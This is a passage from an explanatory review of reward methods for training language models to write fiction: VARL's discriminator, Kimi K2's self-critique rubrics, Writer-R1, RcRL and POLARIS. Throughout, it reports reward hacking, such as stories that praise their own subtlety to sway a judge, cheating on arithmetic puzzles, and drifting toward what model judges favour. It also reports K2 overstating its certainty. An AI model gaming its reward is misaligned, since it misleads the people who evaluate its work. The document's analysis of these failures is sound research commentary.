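where $\rho$ is how often the feature occurs in human stories and $\pi$ how often it occurs in the policy's. About 10% of the human stories had an ominous tone. If half of the policy's stories were ominous, an ominous one would get 0.10/(0.10 + 0.50), or 0.17, and any other would get 0.90/(0.90 + 0.50), or 0.64. Ominous stories would have to beat the human ones nearly four times as often as the rest for training to keep favoring them. Once the proportions match, every story gets 0.5 and the pressure disappears.

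The discriminator sees only a short description, written by Gemini, of each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality. When Damani and colleagues gave it the full text instead, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training.

### More varied, and closer to human stories?

Damani and colleagues evaluated the stories with GPT-5.5, a stronger judge with a different prompt. The stories' win rate against human-written ones rose from 2% to 22%. Training with the judge's verdict alone did marginally better, but with 200 test prompts the 22% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the difference is too small to separate the two methods. Imitation alone lowered the win rate, and its stories tended to lose coherence and fall into repetitive loops. Training with the discriminator alone raised the win rate only slightly.

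The methods differed much more in the kind of stories they produced. GPT-5.5 labelled 200 stories from each method for 15 features, such as genre, tone, pacing and amount of dialogue. Training with the verdict alone produced the narrowest range of labels and the mix least like that of the human stories. More than half of its stories were ominous, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none for the other methods. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human mix.

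A simpler remedy would be to penalize the policy for drifting from the model trained to imitate human stories. Damani and colleagues tested two penalty strengths and no penalty. The stronger penalty kept the stories somewhat more human but limited the win rate, and VARL's stories were still closer to the human ones. The researchers explain that the penalty applies token by token, whereas a quality like tone belongs to the whole story.

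This is good evidence that VARL prevents one kind of collapse, but weaker evidence that the prose is more human, because the labels describe broad choices rather than sentences. The descriptions that the discriminator learns from also cover tone, wordiness and richness of description, so VARL was trained on some of the features that GPT-5.5 later assessed. Damani and colleagues did not have human readers compare the stories.

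VARL also succeeded with a kind of reference that failed in Writing-RL, fixed texts that were very hard to beat, in this case human stories. If a draft wins 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight contain no winner, and the policy learns nothing from them. The training judge may have been more lenient than GPT-5.5, in which case drafts would have won more often. VARL also made more comparisons, since one pass through 25,000 prompts with eight drafts each gives 200,000, about 16 times as many as in Writing-RL.

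### The price of an outside standard

Competition with fixed texts lets developers measure progress, which comparisons within a group don't. A rising win rate against the same human stories shows that the drafts have changed, but not that readers would like the change. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reported that human evaluators found little difference in quality between human and machine-written stories, while a language model judge strongly favored the machine-written ones. The judge gave every machine-written story a perfect score on several dimensions, including originality. With such a judge, a policy can beat human authors by writing more like a language model.

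VARL's discriminator works against this, but the judge still decides which drafts are good enough to receive any reward. Damani and colleagues leave the problem of noisy verifiers to future work, but a language model choosing between two stories is surely a noisy verifier already. Their evidence that the discriminator limits outright cheating comes from arithmetic puzzles, where a program can check the answer. On those puzzles, it cut the rate of cheating from over 96% to about 1%.

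Outside texts also cost money or depend on permission. Lei and colleagues spent $609 on answers from the four stronger models, and about $54 on the judge for each training run. Human stories of professional quality are harder to obtain. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) puts a human story directly into each GRPO group, using 100 anthologies that the team bought and can't release for copyright reasons. Reddit stories are much easier to collect, but they reflect the taste of one forum's voters.

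VARL pushes its policy towards the mix of stories found on Reddit, so a policy that discovered an unusual form and used it often would earn lower rewards, even if the judge liked every example. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) instead rewards variety within a group of stories directly and requires only a minimum level of quality. This avoids tying the policy to any collection of human stories, but it also removes the evidence such a collection gives about how human stories vary.

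## How did Kimi K2 learn from its own critiques?

The systems described so far use one model to write and another to judge. Moonshot AI used Kimi K2 for both, as described in its July 2025 technical report, *Kimi K2*. Moonshot trained K2 as a general assistant, so stories were one kind of task among many. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 compared its own responses, and its reward came from those comparisons. Moonshot calls this the self-critique rubric reward.

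During supervised fine-tuning, Moonshot trained K2 on a mixture of public and in-house preference data so that it could compare two responses when reinforcement learning began. K2 then wrote several responses to each prompt and, acting as the critic, ranked them by comparing pairs against a set of rubrics. Meanwhile, Moonshot kept training the critic on K2's answers to questions that a program can check.

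Suppose K2 writes eight openings about Elena's return to her childhood home. It then compares every pair, which takes 28 verdicts, and training makes the higher-ranked openings more likely. The updated K2 writes and ranks the next eight, so in principle it improves as a critic as it improves as a writer. But because the same model does both jobs, if K2 doesn't recognize "tide of emotion" as a cliché when it writes, it may also miss it when it judges.

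Moonshot doesn't say whether the critic writes a critique before each verdict, as the Writing-Zero judge does, or outputs only the winner, as UniCreative's judge does during training. The name "self-critique" suggests that it writes critiques but doesn't confirm it. It is also unclear whether the writer and the critic share one set of parameters. If they do, training the critic to judge code also changes the model that writes the stories.

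### The published rubrics

The critic uses three kinds of rubric. Core rubrics describe what Moonshot values in an assistant, and prescriptive rubrics are meant to stop reward hacking. Moonshot's data team wrote the third kind for particular types of instruction. Moonshot published the first two kinds.

| Rubric | Kind | What the critic looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity and relevance | Core | A succinct response that covers the request without needless detail, and commits to one answer where the user expects a choice |
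| Conversational fluency and engagement | Core | Natural dialogue, with useful observations, sparing follow-up questions and a fitting tone |
| Objective and grounded interaction | Core | Attention to the request itself, without remarks on the query or flattery of the user |
| Initial praise | Prescriptive | No compliment to the user or the question at the start |
| Explicit justification | Prescriptive | No sentence explaining why the response is good or how it met the request |

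These are standards for a chat assistant, and none of them mentions plot, character or style. They hardly distinguish between the two openings about Elena. Opening A has 23 words and opening B has 24, and neither flatters the user or explains its own merits. If K2 preferred the opening with the doorbell to the one with the tide, something other than these standards would have to explain the preference.

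The literary judgment in K2's critiques could come from the data team's rubrics, which may well include literary criteria, though Moonshot hasn't published them. It could also come from K2 itself. Moonshot can make some rubrics mandatory, but otherwise K2 weighs them against its "internal priors", the preferences it already has. For a short story, those priors may matter more than anything in the table.

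The rule against explicit justification does bear directly on creative writing, because it targets the exploit that Jia and colleagues described, a text that ends by praising itself. In the first section's example, the opening with a note about its own subtle treatment of grief scored 8 and the other three scored 6. If the rule lowered that opening's score by 3 points, to 5, the score would be below the group's average and training would discourage the note. A policy could still get around the rule, for instance by having Elena's sister remark on how quietly Elena carries her grief. The remark would praise the story's subtlety as the note did, but as part of the story.

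### From a ranking to a reward

Moonshot trains K2 with an algorithm from an earlier model, Kimi K1.5. For each prompt $x$, the model from the previous step, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, writes $K$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_K$. Training then adjusts the new model, $\pi_\theta$, to minimize

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(r(x,y_i) - \bar r(x) - \tau \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

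Here $r$ is a response's reward, $\bar r$ is the mean reward of the group, and $\tau$ is a positive constant that keeps the steps small. A response's squared term reaches zero when

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)} = e^{(r(x,y_i) - \bar r(x))/\tau}$$

So the objective sets a target for how many times more or less likely each response should become. A response with an average reward has a target of 1, so its probability should stay the same. Training only moves towards these targets, and it can't meet them all exactly because the probabilities of all possible texts must add up to one.

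Moonshot doesn't explain how it turns the critic's ranking into the numbers this formula needs, and the choice makes a difference. For the four openings that scored 9, 7, 7 and 1 in the first section, one option is to use the scores divided by 10. Another is to use the share of the other three openings that each one beats, counting a tie as half. In this example, $\tau$ is 0.5, an invented value.

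| Opening | Score as reward | Target multiple | Share beaten as reward | Target multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.82 | 1.0 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.22 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.22 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.0 | 0.37 |

The scores reinforce openings 2 and 3, while the ranking neither reinforces nor discourages them. The difference grows when the critic gives the openings similar scores. If they had scored 7.3, 7.1, 7.1 and 6.5, the targets from scores would shrink to 1.06, 1.02, 1.02 and 0.90, but the targets from the ranking would not change.

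K2's objective doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so in principle it avoids GRPO's flaw of inflating trivial gaps between responses. But this works only if the rewards reflect the size of the gaps, which a plain ranking doesn't record. Moonshot may have kept that information, for example by having the critic score each pair, but the published account describes only ranking.

During reinforcement learning, Moonshot also uses a second loss that trains K2 to imitate hand-selected, high-quality samples, so that it doesn't forget what it has learned or overfit to the training tasks. This might also limit how far K2's prose can drift if the samples include literary writing, but Moonshot doesn't specify whether they do.

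### Length budgets and sampling temperature

Reinforcement learning tends to make responses longer, so Moonshot sets a token limit for each response based on the type of task. Responses that exceed the limit are cut off and penalized. The limit removes one easy way for K2 to score well with a judge that favors long texts. It could also hurt a story that needs to be longer, but Moonshot doesn't report the limit for creative writing, so it's hard to know how often that happened.

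The other adjustment concerns temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely words. At temperature $T$, the model raises each word's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose that after "The house was" K2 gives "silent" a probability of 80%, "empty" 15% and "sold" 5%. At a temperature of 2, these become 59%, 26% and 15%, so "sold" is three times as likely as before.

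Moonshot found that a high sampling temperature early in training was crucial for creative writing and complex reasoning, because varied drafts help the model find good approaches before it settles on one. Moonshot lowered the temperature as training went on, since too much randomness makes the finished model unreliable.

This partly addresses the problem of flaws that all the drafts share. In the earlier example, only about one group in 63 had a draft that opened with an object instead of a feeling. If a higher temperature made such openings three times as common, about one group in 21 would have one. The critic would get more chances to reward such an opening, but it would also see more nonsense and would still have to prefer the right draft.

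### Does practice on checkable tasks teach literary judgment?

Moonshot claims that training the critic on tasks with checkable answers grounds its subjective judgments in verifiable data and improves its performance on tasks that have no right answer.

The training data is easy to produce. If K2 writes 16 solutions to a mathematics problem and 8 are correct, pairing each correct solution with each wrong one gives 64 preference pairs with reliable labels, and nobody has to read them. Moonshot doesn't describe the format of its data, so this is only the most obvious method. Moonshot also selects mathematics and science problems of moderate difficulty for K2, so most groups of solutions should contain both right and wrong answers. The Writing-Zero judge lacked that advantage and ended up with few usable pairs.

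Some of what the critic learns this way could plausibly help it judge stories. A critic that has compared many correct and incorrect solutions may become better at noticing when a text ignores part of the request or contradicts itself. It may also get better at following a plot, which seems closer to checkable reasoning than judging a metaphor does. In the LitBench study, following the plot was associated with more accurate verdicts. K2's instruction-following tasks also include a separate check for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. If the critic also learned from those tasks, it might be less swayed by a story that praises itself.

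But a critic can't learn from mathematics problems that the phrase "the tide of emotion" is stale. Results from other judges are also discouraging. The public scalar models that Jia and colleagues tested excelled on a general benchmark but did little better than chance on writing. AceMath, Nvidia's judge for mathematics, also did little better than chance on ByteDance's benchmark. These models differ from K2's critic in many ways, so the results don't refute Moonshot's claim, but Moonshot needs to provide evidence for it.

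Another weakness is that the critic trains on K2's answers to checkable questions, such as mathematics and coding tasks. Moonshot argues that the critic recalibrates as the policy changes because it trains on the policy's latest responses. But if K2 develops a new trick in its fiction, such as ending every story with a wistful fragment, those responses won't reveal it, and the critic will keep judging stories by its old standards.

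Moonshot could easily test directly whether updating the critic improves its judgment. It could freeze one copy of the critic after supervised fine-tuning, update another as usual, and compare both copies' judgments with readers' choices between stories. The Kimi K2 report includes no such comparison and no figure for the critic's accuracy on creative writing.

### Who awarded the 85%?

Moonshot's main evidence of K2's writing ability comes from Arena-Hard 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended prompts with a separate creative writing section. Each figure below is a win rate, the percentage of comparisons a model won.

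| Model | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 54.5 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 59.7 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.7 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.9 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.9 | 59.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.6 | 54.6 |

K2 has a large lead in creative writing. Against the same opponent, K2 won 85.0% of the time and Claude Opus 4 won 68.5%, which under the Bradley-Terry formula implies that K2 would beat Claude Opus 4 about 72% of the time. Moonshot ran every model without extended reasoning, so the table doesn't show K2's rivals at their best.

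The judge on Arena-Hard is also a language model, which Moonshot doesn't name. K2 was trained to produce writing that it rated highly itself, so it may have learned to write well, or it may have learned to write what language models rate highly. This benchmark can't separate the two, even if the judge isn't K2, because two language models can share preferences that human readers don't. Lei and colleagues chose their training judge with this problem in mind.

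The two columns are consistent with either explanation. K2 trails Claude Opus 4 by 5 points on hard prompts but leads it by more than 16 in creative writing, so whatever gave K2 its advantage had a much larger effect in writing than elsewhere. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Moonshot had no part in training, shows nearly as large a jump between the columns.

Moonshot also compared K2 with three other models on its own collection of Chinese user queries. K2 won 65.4% of comparisons with ChatGPT-4o, 64.6% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 59.6% with DeepSeek-V3, and lost about 17% against each. The queries cover open-ended use in general, not only writing. Moonshot doesn't identify the judges, and it keeps the queries private to prevent overfitting, so nobody else can repeat the test.

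Evidence from human readers comes from the LMSYS Arena, a public website where people put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. On 17 July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models, based on more than 3,000 votes. The ranking is good evidence that people liked using K2, but it doesn't measure how well K2 writes fiction, because voters could ask about anything, from a bug in their code to a holiday plan.

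None of these results isolates the effect of the self-critique reward. K2's prose also depends on 15.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, on fine-tuning examples that people and language models had filtered, and on the hand-selected samples that it continued to imitate. Measuring the critic's contribution would require training the same model without the critic, and Moonshot reports no such run. Other researchers can't measure it by comparing the two versions that Moonshot released, the pretrained model and the finished one, because the finished one also went through all of the fine-tuning.

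Even so, the idea that rubrics explain K2's writing spread quickly. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), a blog post published three days after the report, makes the connection in its title. Moonshot also credits the method with improving creative writing. The explanation is plausible, but both claims are inferences from the system's design and the quality of its output.

### An overconfident assistant

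Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may favor responses that sound confident, even when a question is ambiguous or a matter of opinion. It attributes this to the prescriptive rules, which forbid disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and to the preference for clarity, which rewards a single direct answer. K2 may therefore sometimes overstate its certainty. Moonshot doesn't measure how often this happens, but suggests that later versions of the rubrics could treat uncertainty more carefully.

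The explanation doesn't match the published rules, because neither of the two prescriptive rubrics forbids hedging. One concerns praise for the user and the other praise for the response, and praising a response is nearly the opposite of adding a disclaimer. Either Moonshot used rules that it left off the list, or the description of the side effect refers to an earlier version of the rules. So readers can't assume the five published rubrics are everything the critic was told.

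The effect of this bias on fiction is less clear. A narrator who admits that she may have misremembered the doorbell uses the same words as an assistant hedging an answer. A critic that applied the rule mechanically would push K2 towards narrators who are always sure of themselves, while a better one would treat the doubt as the character's. Moonshot discusses the side effect only for questions and recommendations.

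### Kimi K2.5 and K3

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's report on its next major model, extends the approach. Moonshot now calls the judges generative reward models and uses them for chat, coding agents, search agents, and agents that produce documents or other artifacts. The judges assess helpfulness, relevance, level of detail, instruction following, and the aesthetic quality of artifacts. Moonshot says they give fine-grained evaluations, not just a pass or a fail, which may mean that the reward now depends on how much better one response is than another.

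To reduce reward hacking, Moonshot uses several rubrics suited to different kinds of task. Whether this helps depends on how it assigns them. Suppose the model adds a note praising its story's subtlety, and the note earns an average reward of 0.6 under one rubric and nothing under three others. If training picks one of the four at random for each comparison, the note earns only 0.15 on average. But if Moonshot gives each type of task its own rubric, as its wording may mean, a trick that works under the story rubric will work on every story.

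For K2.5, Moonshot also changed the training objective, replacing K2's single probability ratio for the whole response with a separate ratio for each token. Once a token's probability has moved outside a set range, the reward no longer pushes it up or down, whether the response was good or bad. In GRPO, the limit applies only when the probability has moved in the direction the reward favors. Moonshot made the change to keep training stable on long tasks that use many tools, not to improve writing.

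K2's self-critique may have influenced K2.5 more directly through K2.5's fine-tuning data, which includes responses written by K2. If the self-critique reward gave K2 stylistic habits, K2.5 could have learned them by imitation before its own reinforcement learning began.

The main evaluation in *Kimi K2.5* covers reasoning, coding, agents, images, video and computer use, but not creative writing. It therefore has no later score to compare with the 85.0 on Arena-Hard, and it's unclear whether the new judges made the prose better or worse.

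The pattern continued with Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters released in July 2026. The launch post by Kimi (2026) focuses on coding, agents and visual work. It includes no creative writing benchmark and doesn't explain how Moonshot rewards creative writing. Moonshot concedes in the post that K3 is still clearly less pleasant to use than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't specify in what way, so the gap may or may not involve K3's prose. The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), mentions reinforcement learning across "general, agentic, and coding domains". Creative writing presumably falls under the general domain, as it did for K2.

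### What other developers have disclosed

The methods other developers have published for rewarding writing may not be the ones they used for their released models. Liu and colleagues, some of them at DeepSeek, didn't present their method for training judges as the one used for a DeepSeek chat model. The outside blogger on K2 reports that DeepSeek avoided language model judges in the post-training of its R1 model because of reward hacking. This account is secondhand, but it is compatible with the research by Liu and colleagues, since a company can study such judges without using them for a particular model. Similarly, the Alibaba groups behind Writing-Zero and the storytelling system trained research models. Their papers show what parts of Alibaba have tried, but not whether the public Qwen models learned to write the same way.

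*Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a complete, open training recipe that differs from Moonshot's. For open-ended quality, its developers used an existing scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, instead of a critic or newly collected human labels. The policy trained on its own responses to prompts from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, and the developers subtracted a penalty from the reward that grew with response length. They had also considered Arena Human Preference, a dataset whose responses are by far the longest, and found that the reward model gave high scores to both its preferred and rejected answers.

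The recipe is much easier to reproduce than K2's, because anyone can download the reward model and the prompts. Its suitability for fiction is doubtful, since two earlier Skywork models scored close to chance on ByteDance's writing benchmark, though the newer one may do better. The developers report win rates on Arena-Hard 2.0, which Moonshot also used, including its creative-writing part. Every five training steps, they also used the reward model to score the policy's answers to the benchmark's prompts. If those scores influenced which version they released, the benchmark is not a fully independent test.

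## Do written rubrics give a better signal?

Moonshot's published rubrics for Kimi K2 don't cover literary quality. Three research groups have since published more specific writing rubrics and the results of training small models with them. A rubric splits the question of which text is better into items that a judge can score separately, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the scores. This sum can miss things, as an invented example shows.

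### One story, two ways of scoring it

Suppose the policy is prompted to write a very short story about a woman who returns to her childhood home, and the story must include the garden. The policy writes two drafts.

> C. Elena walked through the empty house, remembering her mother's songs. In the garden stood the apple tree they had planted together. It had grown tall, and so had she. She picked one apple, closed the gate and drove home, ready to begin again.

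> D. The new owners had kept her father's doorbell. Elena rang it twice before she remembered that she had only come to read the meter. The man led her down to the cellar. "Hang on," he said, "the switch is hard to find." Her hand was already on it.

A judge that gives one overall verdict might score C at 5 and D at 8, because D's last line shows that Elena knows the house better than its owner does. Suppose the same judge instead scores five equally weighted items.

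| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alignment | 10 | 4 |
| Plot coherence | 8 | 7 |
| Character depth | 6 | 7 |
| Atmosphere and sensory detail | 7 | 5 |
| Originality | 3 | 9 |
| **Rubric average** | **6.8** | **6.4** |
| **Overall verdict** | **5** | **8** |

The rubric scores C, the duller story, above D. D loses 6 points to C for leaving out the garden, which cancels its lead in originality, and C's winning margin comes from atmosphere. Someone who really needed a garden might agree with this result. D would win if originality counted for more than 25% of the total, but the designer can't work out the right weight from the stories.

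Reweighting doesn't solve every problem, though. Suppose the policy adds a sentence before the last line of D: "The smell of old apples from the garden filled her with longing." The judge might raise prompt alignment to 9 and atmosphere to 8, and lower originality to 8, which would raise the average from 6.4 to 7.8. But the new sentence states the feeling that readers previously had to infer from the ending, so the overall verdict might fall from 8 to 6. Each item score is defensible, but no item covers how the new sentence affects the ending.

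### Rubrics written for each request

A fixed list of items will suit some stories badly, so *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a separate rubric for every request. The model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, follows three steps borrowed from grounded theory, a method social scientists use to build categories from raw notes. It first lists 15 to 20 qualities that might matter for the request. It then merges overlapping ones until 5 to 8 remain, at least half of them specific to the request. Finally, it describes what earns each score, in bands of two points. For the story about Elena, one item might be how distinctive the house feels, with a score of 1 or 2 if it could be anyone's.

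Each request therefore has its own rubric, which stays the same throughout training. Baidu's AC-GenRM also generates its criteria from the prompt alone. Writer-R1 is unusual because its policy receives the rubric before writing, so the rubric serves as both instructions and marking scheme.

During reinforcement learning, Qwen3-32B is also the judge. It gives every item a score and a comment, and the reward is the share of the available points that the draft earned:

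$$r = \frac{\sum_k s_k}{\sum_k s_k^{\max}}$$

Here $s_k$ is the score on item $k$ and $s_k^{\max}$ is the highest possible score on that item. An item has 5 to 8 bands, so its maximum score is between 10 and 16. An item with 8 bands counts 1.6 times as much as one with 5, whether or not it matters more to the story.

The scoring prompt has the judge give each score before commenting on that item, so the comment can't inform the score. The prompt includes the draft and the rubric but not the original request, so if the rubric omits the garden, nothing in the prompt indicates that the story needed one.

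Qwen3-32B rewrote and expanded about 6,000 existing writing prompts into 19,000 for training. For 15,000 of them, it wrote five answers each, and the policy learned to imitate the one that scored highest on the rubric. Reinforcement learning used the remaining 4,000 or so, with eight drafts per prompt. To test the three-step method, Zhao and colleagues repeated the whole process with rubrics that Qwen3-32B wrote in a single call. The scores below are for the 4-billion-parameter model on WritingBench, on a scale from 0 to 1.

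| Training | All requests | Literature and art |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.64 |
| Imitation without rubrics | 0.725 | 0.66 |
| Imitation with single-call rubrics | 0.719 | 0.65 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.766 | 0.78 |
| Imitation with three-step rubrics | 0.816 | 0.77 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.863 | 0.84 |

Single-call rubrics did not help during imitation, but three-step rubrics raised the score by 0.091. Written criteria seem to help only if they are good, as Liu and colleagues found with judges of chat answers.

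About three quarters of the full method's gain came before any reinforcement learning, from better example texts and from a rubric that the model could read as it wrote. The model also gets a rubric for each request during testing, written by a small model trained to write them. Using the rubric as a reward added 0.047 overall, whether the rubrics were written in a single call or in three steps. Literature and art gained the most from this reward, 0.13 with single-call rubrics and 0.07 with three-step ones. But no version used reinforcement learning without a rubric, so any reasonable reward might have produced some of this gain.

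Four experts also scored anonymized answers. Their average score rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.592 to 0.741 for an 8-billion-parameter one. However, the experts were also filling in a rubric, using WritingBench's criteria and scoring scale, so their scores don't show which text they preferred to read. Both models also scored lowest in literature and art, out of six areas, whenever other language models did the scoring. Two of the three such judges with published breakdowns scored the smaller model below LongWriter-Zero, a larger writing model, in that area.

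### One criterion at a time

Writer-R1 depends on a judge much larger than the policy. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) asked in *Rubric Curriculum RL* whether a small model could instead learn from its own judgments. Their method, RcRL, trains the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B on only 200 prompts, which the model wrote by working backwards from short stories. The judge is a frozen copy of the model from before RcRL training.

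The method relies on what the researchers call the generation-verification gap, meaning that a model can recognize a better story more easily than it can write one. To test this, they had Qwen3 write several stories for a prompt, compare every pair, and pick the one that won most often. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then compared the chosen stories with others for the same prompt. The chosen stories won more than half of the time, even when Qwen3 had only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion one. Because GPT-5.2's judgments were the measure of quality, these results show only that Qwen3's preferences overlap with GPT-5.2's.

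Motwani and colleagues prove that the gap for a choice between two drafts is the product of two factors, how much the drafts differ in quality and how much better than chance the judge is at ranking them. Suppose two drafts differ by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the judge picks the better one 57.5% of the time. Choosing with the judge's help then improves on a random draft by

$$0.2 \times (0.575 - 0.5) = 0.015$$

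on average. The gain disappears if all the drafts become alike or if the judge can no longer tell them apart. It turns negative if the policy learns to write drafts that the judge wrongly prefers. The researchers' remedy is to keep changing what the judge looks for.

Training starts with one criterion, prompt alignment. Every 100 steps it adds another, beginning with plot coherence and then character depth, and ending after 1,200 steps with narrative voice and originality. For each criterion, the judge compares all pairs among eight drafts, and a draft's score is the share of the other seven that it beats. The newest criterion gets half of the weight and the earlier ones split the other half:

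$$R = \tfrac{1}{2} W_{\text{new}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{mean}(W_{\text{old}})$$

If a draft beats six of the other seven on character depth, three on plot coherence and four on prompt alignment, its reward in the third phase is 0.68. Later criteria get little weight in total, even though each has the largest weight for a time. Over all 1,300 steps, prompt alignment accounts for about 20% of the weight and originality for about 4%.

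The researchers trained some versions using all of the criteria from the start instead of a curriculum, and others in which the judge scored each story alone. The figures are win rates against the untrained model, with GPT-5.2 as the judge.

| Training | FictionBench | Creative Writing Bench v3 |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria at once, stories scored alone | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| All criteria at once, stories compared | 69.6% | 68.2% |
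| Curriculum, stories scored alone | 55.7% | 61.4% |
| Curriculum, stories compared (RcRL) | 73.9% | 69.3% |

Comparing stories made a large difference on both benchmarks, while adding the curriculum helped by 4 points at most. On a third benchmark, which checks whether stories include required elements, the version that compared stories without a curriculum scored slightly higher than RcRL (82.0 against 80.9). A FictionBench evaluation uses only 40 pairs of stories, so a win rate near 70% has a margin of error of roughly 14 points. The curriculum does seem to keep the model's writing more varied. RcRL kept 93% of its initial entropy, but without the curriculum this fell to 83% within 300 steps.

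Motwani and colleagues ordered their criteria so that the model would learn to write coherent stories before it tried to be original. Three random orders did as well or better on FictionBench, with win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%. The researchers conclude that regularly shifting the weight between criteria helps, whatever the sequence. On another benchmark, however, the same three orders scored 51.4%, 62.1% and 72.1%, against 69.3% for the designed order. One random order also has exactly the same results as the designed order on two of the three benchmarks, which may be a copying error. The designed order has no demonstrated advantage, but these results don't establish that any order will do.

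In the human check, three annotators each judged 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model had written them. They preferred RcRL's story 70.5% of the time, with moderate agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.548, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The other story always came from the untrained model, so the result supports the method as a whole but can't separate the rubric's effect from that of the comparisons.

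### Taking points off for bad prose

The rubrics above reward good qualities, and POLARIS, by Rajendhran and colleagues, also subtracts points for faults. The team trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B on 1,388 pairs of a prompt and a published story. The stories came from the 100 anthologies that the team had bought, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote a prompt that might have produced each one. Training took about 48 hours on four A100 GPUs and cost just under $500 in total, including about $60 for the judge.

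Gemini 3 Flash also scores the drafts. Its rubric has six strengths worth up to 100 points together, such as narrative arc, character depth and voice. Ten faults can cost up to 151, among them generic language, over-explanation and predictability. The judge can also add a bonus or a penalty of up to 8 points each for anything the rubric doesn't list, and it has to support its scores with evidence from the text. The raw score is

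$$s = P - N + B - D$$

where $P$ is the points for strengths, $N$ the points lost for faults, $B$ the bonus and $D$ the extra penalty. The program divides this by 108, the highest possible score, and subtracts penalties for repetition and for missing the requested length.

It also scales the reward down for short drafts, because when faults are added up, a writer can avoid most of them by writing less. A story a quarter as long as requested keeps only half of its reward.

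The team gives three reasons for not training a reward model. It reduces quality to one number, so a developer can't tell which aspect of the writing improved. It needs its own training pipeline, and it can become less reliable as the policy's drafts diverge from the reward model's training texts. A large general-purpose judge avoids the first two problems but only partly avoids the third. It was trained on many more kinds of text, but its preferences stay fixed while the policy trains, so the policy can still learn to exploit them.

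Each GRPO group in POLARIS consists of five drafts and the human story. To see how much the human story contributed, the team trained a second version with six drafts and no human story, and a third that only imitated the human stories. The table gives their scores from GPT-5.4 on the training rubric and on EQ-Bench Creative, a benchmark with its own criteria.

| Model | Training rubric | EQ-Bench Creative |
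|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 18.5 | 59.2 |
| Imitating the human stories | −60.6 | 26.7 |
| Rubric reward, no human story in the group | 49.7 | 69.7 |
| Rubric reward with the human story (POLARIS) | 52.1 | 70.3 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the rubric reward. The human story added 2.4 points on the training rubric. It helped more on requests for stories of 8,000 to 12,000 words, which are two to three times as long as anything in the training set. Each version was trained only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

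The published human stories scored 68.7 on the same rubric, above every model except GPT-5.4, which gave its own stories 72.4. This is a good sign for the rubric, although the prompts came from the human stories, which gave those stories an advantage on following the prompt.

Two annotators also used a separate writing rubric to score 60 answers to benchmark prompts, one at a time and without knowing which model wrote each answer. The team calculated win rates from the overall scores, counting a tie as half a win. POLARIS won 67.5% of comparisons with the untrained model and 51.2% with Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times its size, which is effectively a draw. But the training rubric had put POLARIS well ahead of the larger model, at 52.1 to 42.8. The annotators scored different texts by different criteria from those used in the training-rubric evaluation, and they agreed only modestly with each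 other, so this only suggests that the training rubric overstated the gain.

### Is literary merit a sum of items?

Rubrics are easier to work with than a single verdict. A developer can average item scores from thousands of drafts and see that character depth is rising while dialogue isn't, which is hard to learn from thousands of written critiques. Rubrics are also easy to change. When Rajendhran and colleagues found that rewarding strengths alone led to consistently purple prose, they added overwrought language to the list of faults. With a trained reward model, the same correction would probably have required new preference pairs and another round of training.

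Motwani and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for judging criteria separately. They show that if an overall verdict weighs $K$ criteria equally and the two stories are nearly even, the verdict carries only $1/K^2$ as much information about any one criterion as a direct question would. With five criteria, one question about dialogue gives as much information about the dialogue as roughly 25 overall verdicts.

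This advantage shrinks when the judge has to produce a single reward for the whole story, which is what the policy receives. Under the same assumptions, the average of five separate verdicts is exactly as informative about the total as five repeated overall verdicts. Separate items would still help if the judge's errors were less correlated across different questions than across repeats of the same question. That is plausible, since eight votes barely improved the Writing-Zero judge, but none of the three projects measured it.

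The assumption that overall quality is a weighted sum is harder to defend. Motwani and colleagues trained separate models on one criterion each, such as plot coherence or character development, for 200 steps. The win rate on the trained criterion kept rising, but the win rate on overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then fell. So past a certain point, a model can get better at an item by making the story worse, as happened with the added sentence about apples. Summing many items might limit this, because a loss on one would offset a gain on another, but only if the rubric includes an item for whatever got worse.

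Even that may not be enough. The POLARIS annotators complained of heavy, over-insistent language and contradictory details, although the rubric had penalized both faults throughout training. Either the judge didn't notice them reliably or the points gained elsewhere outweighed the penalties.

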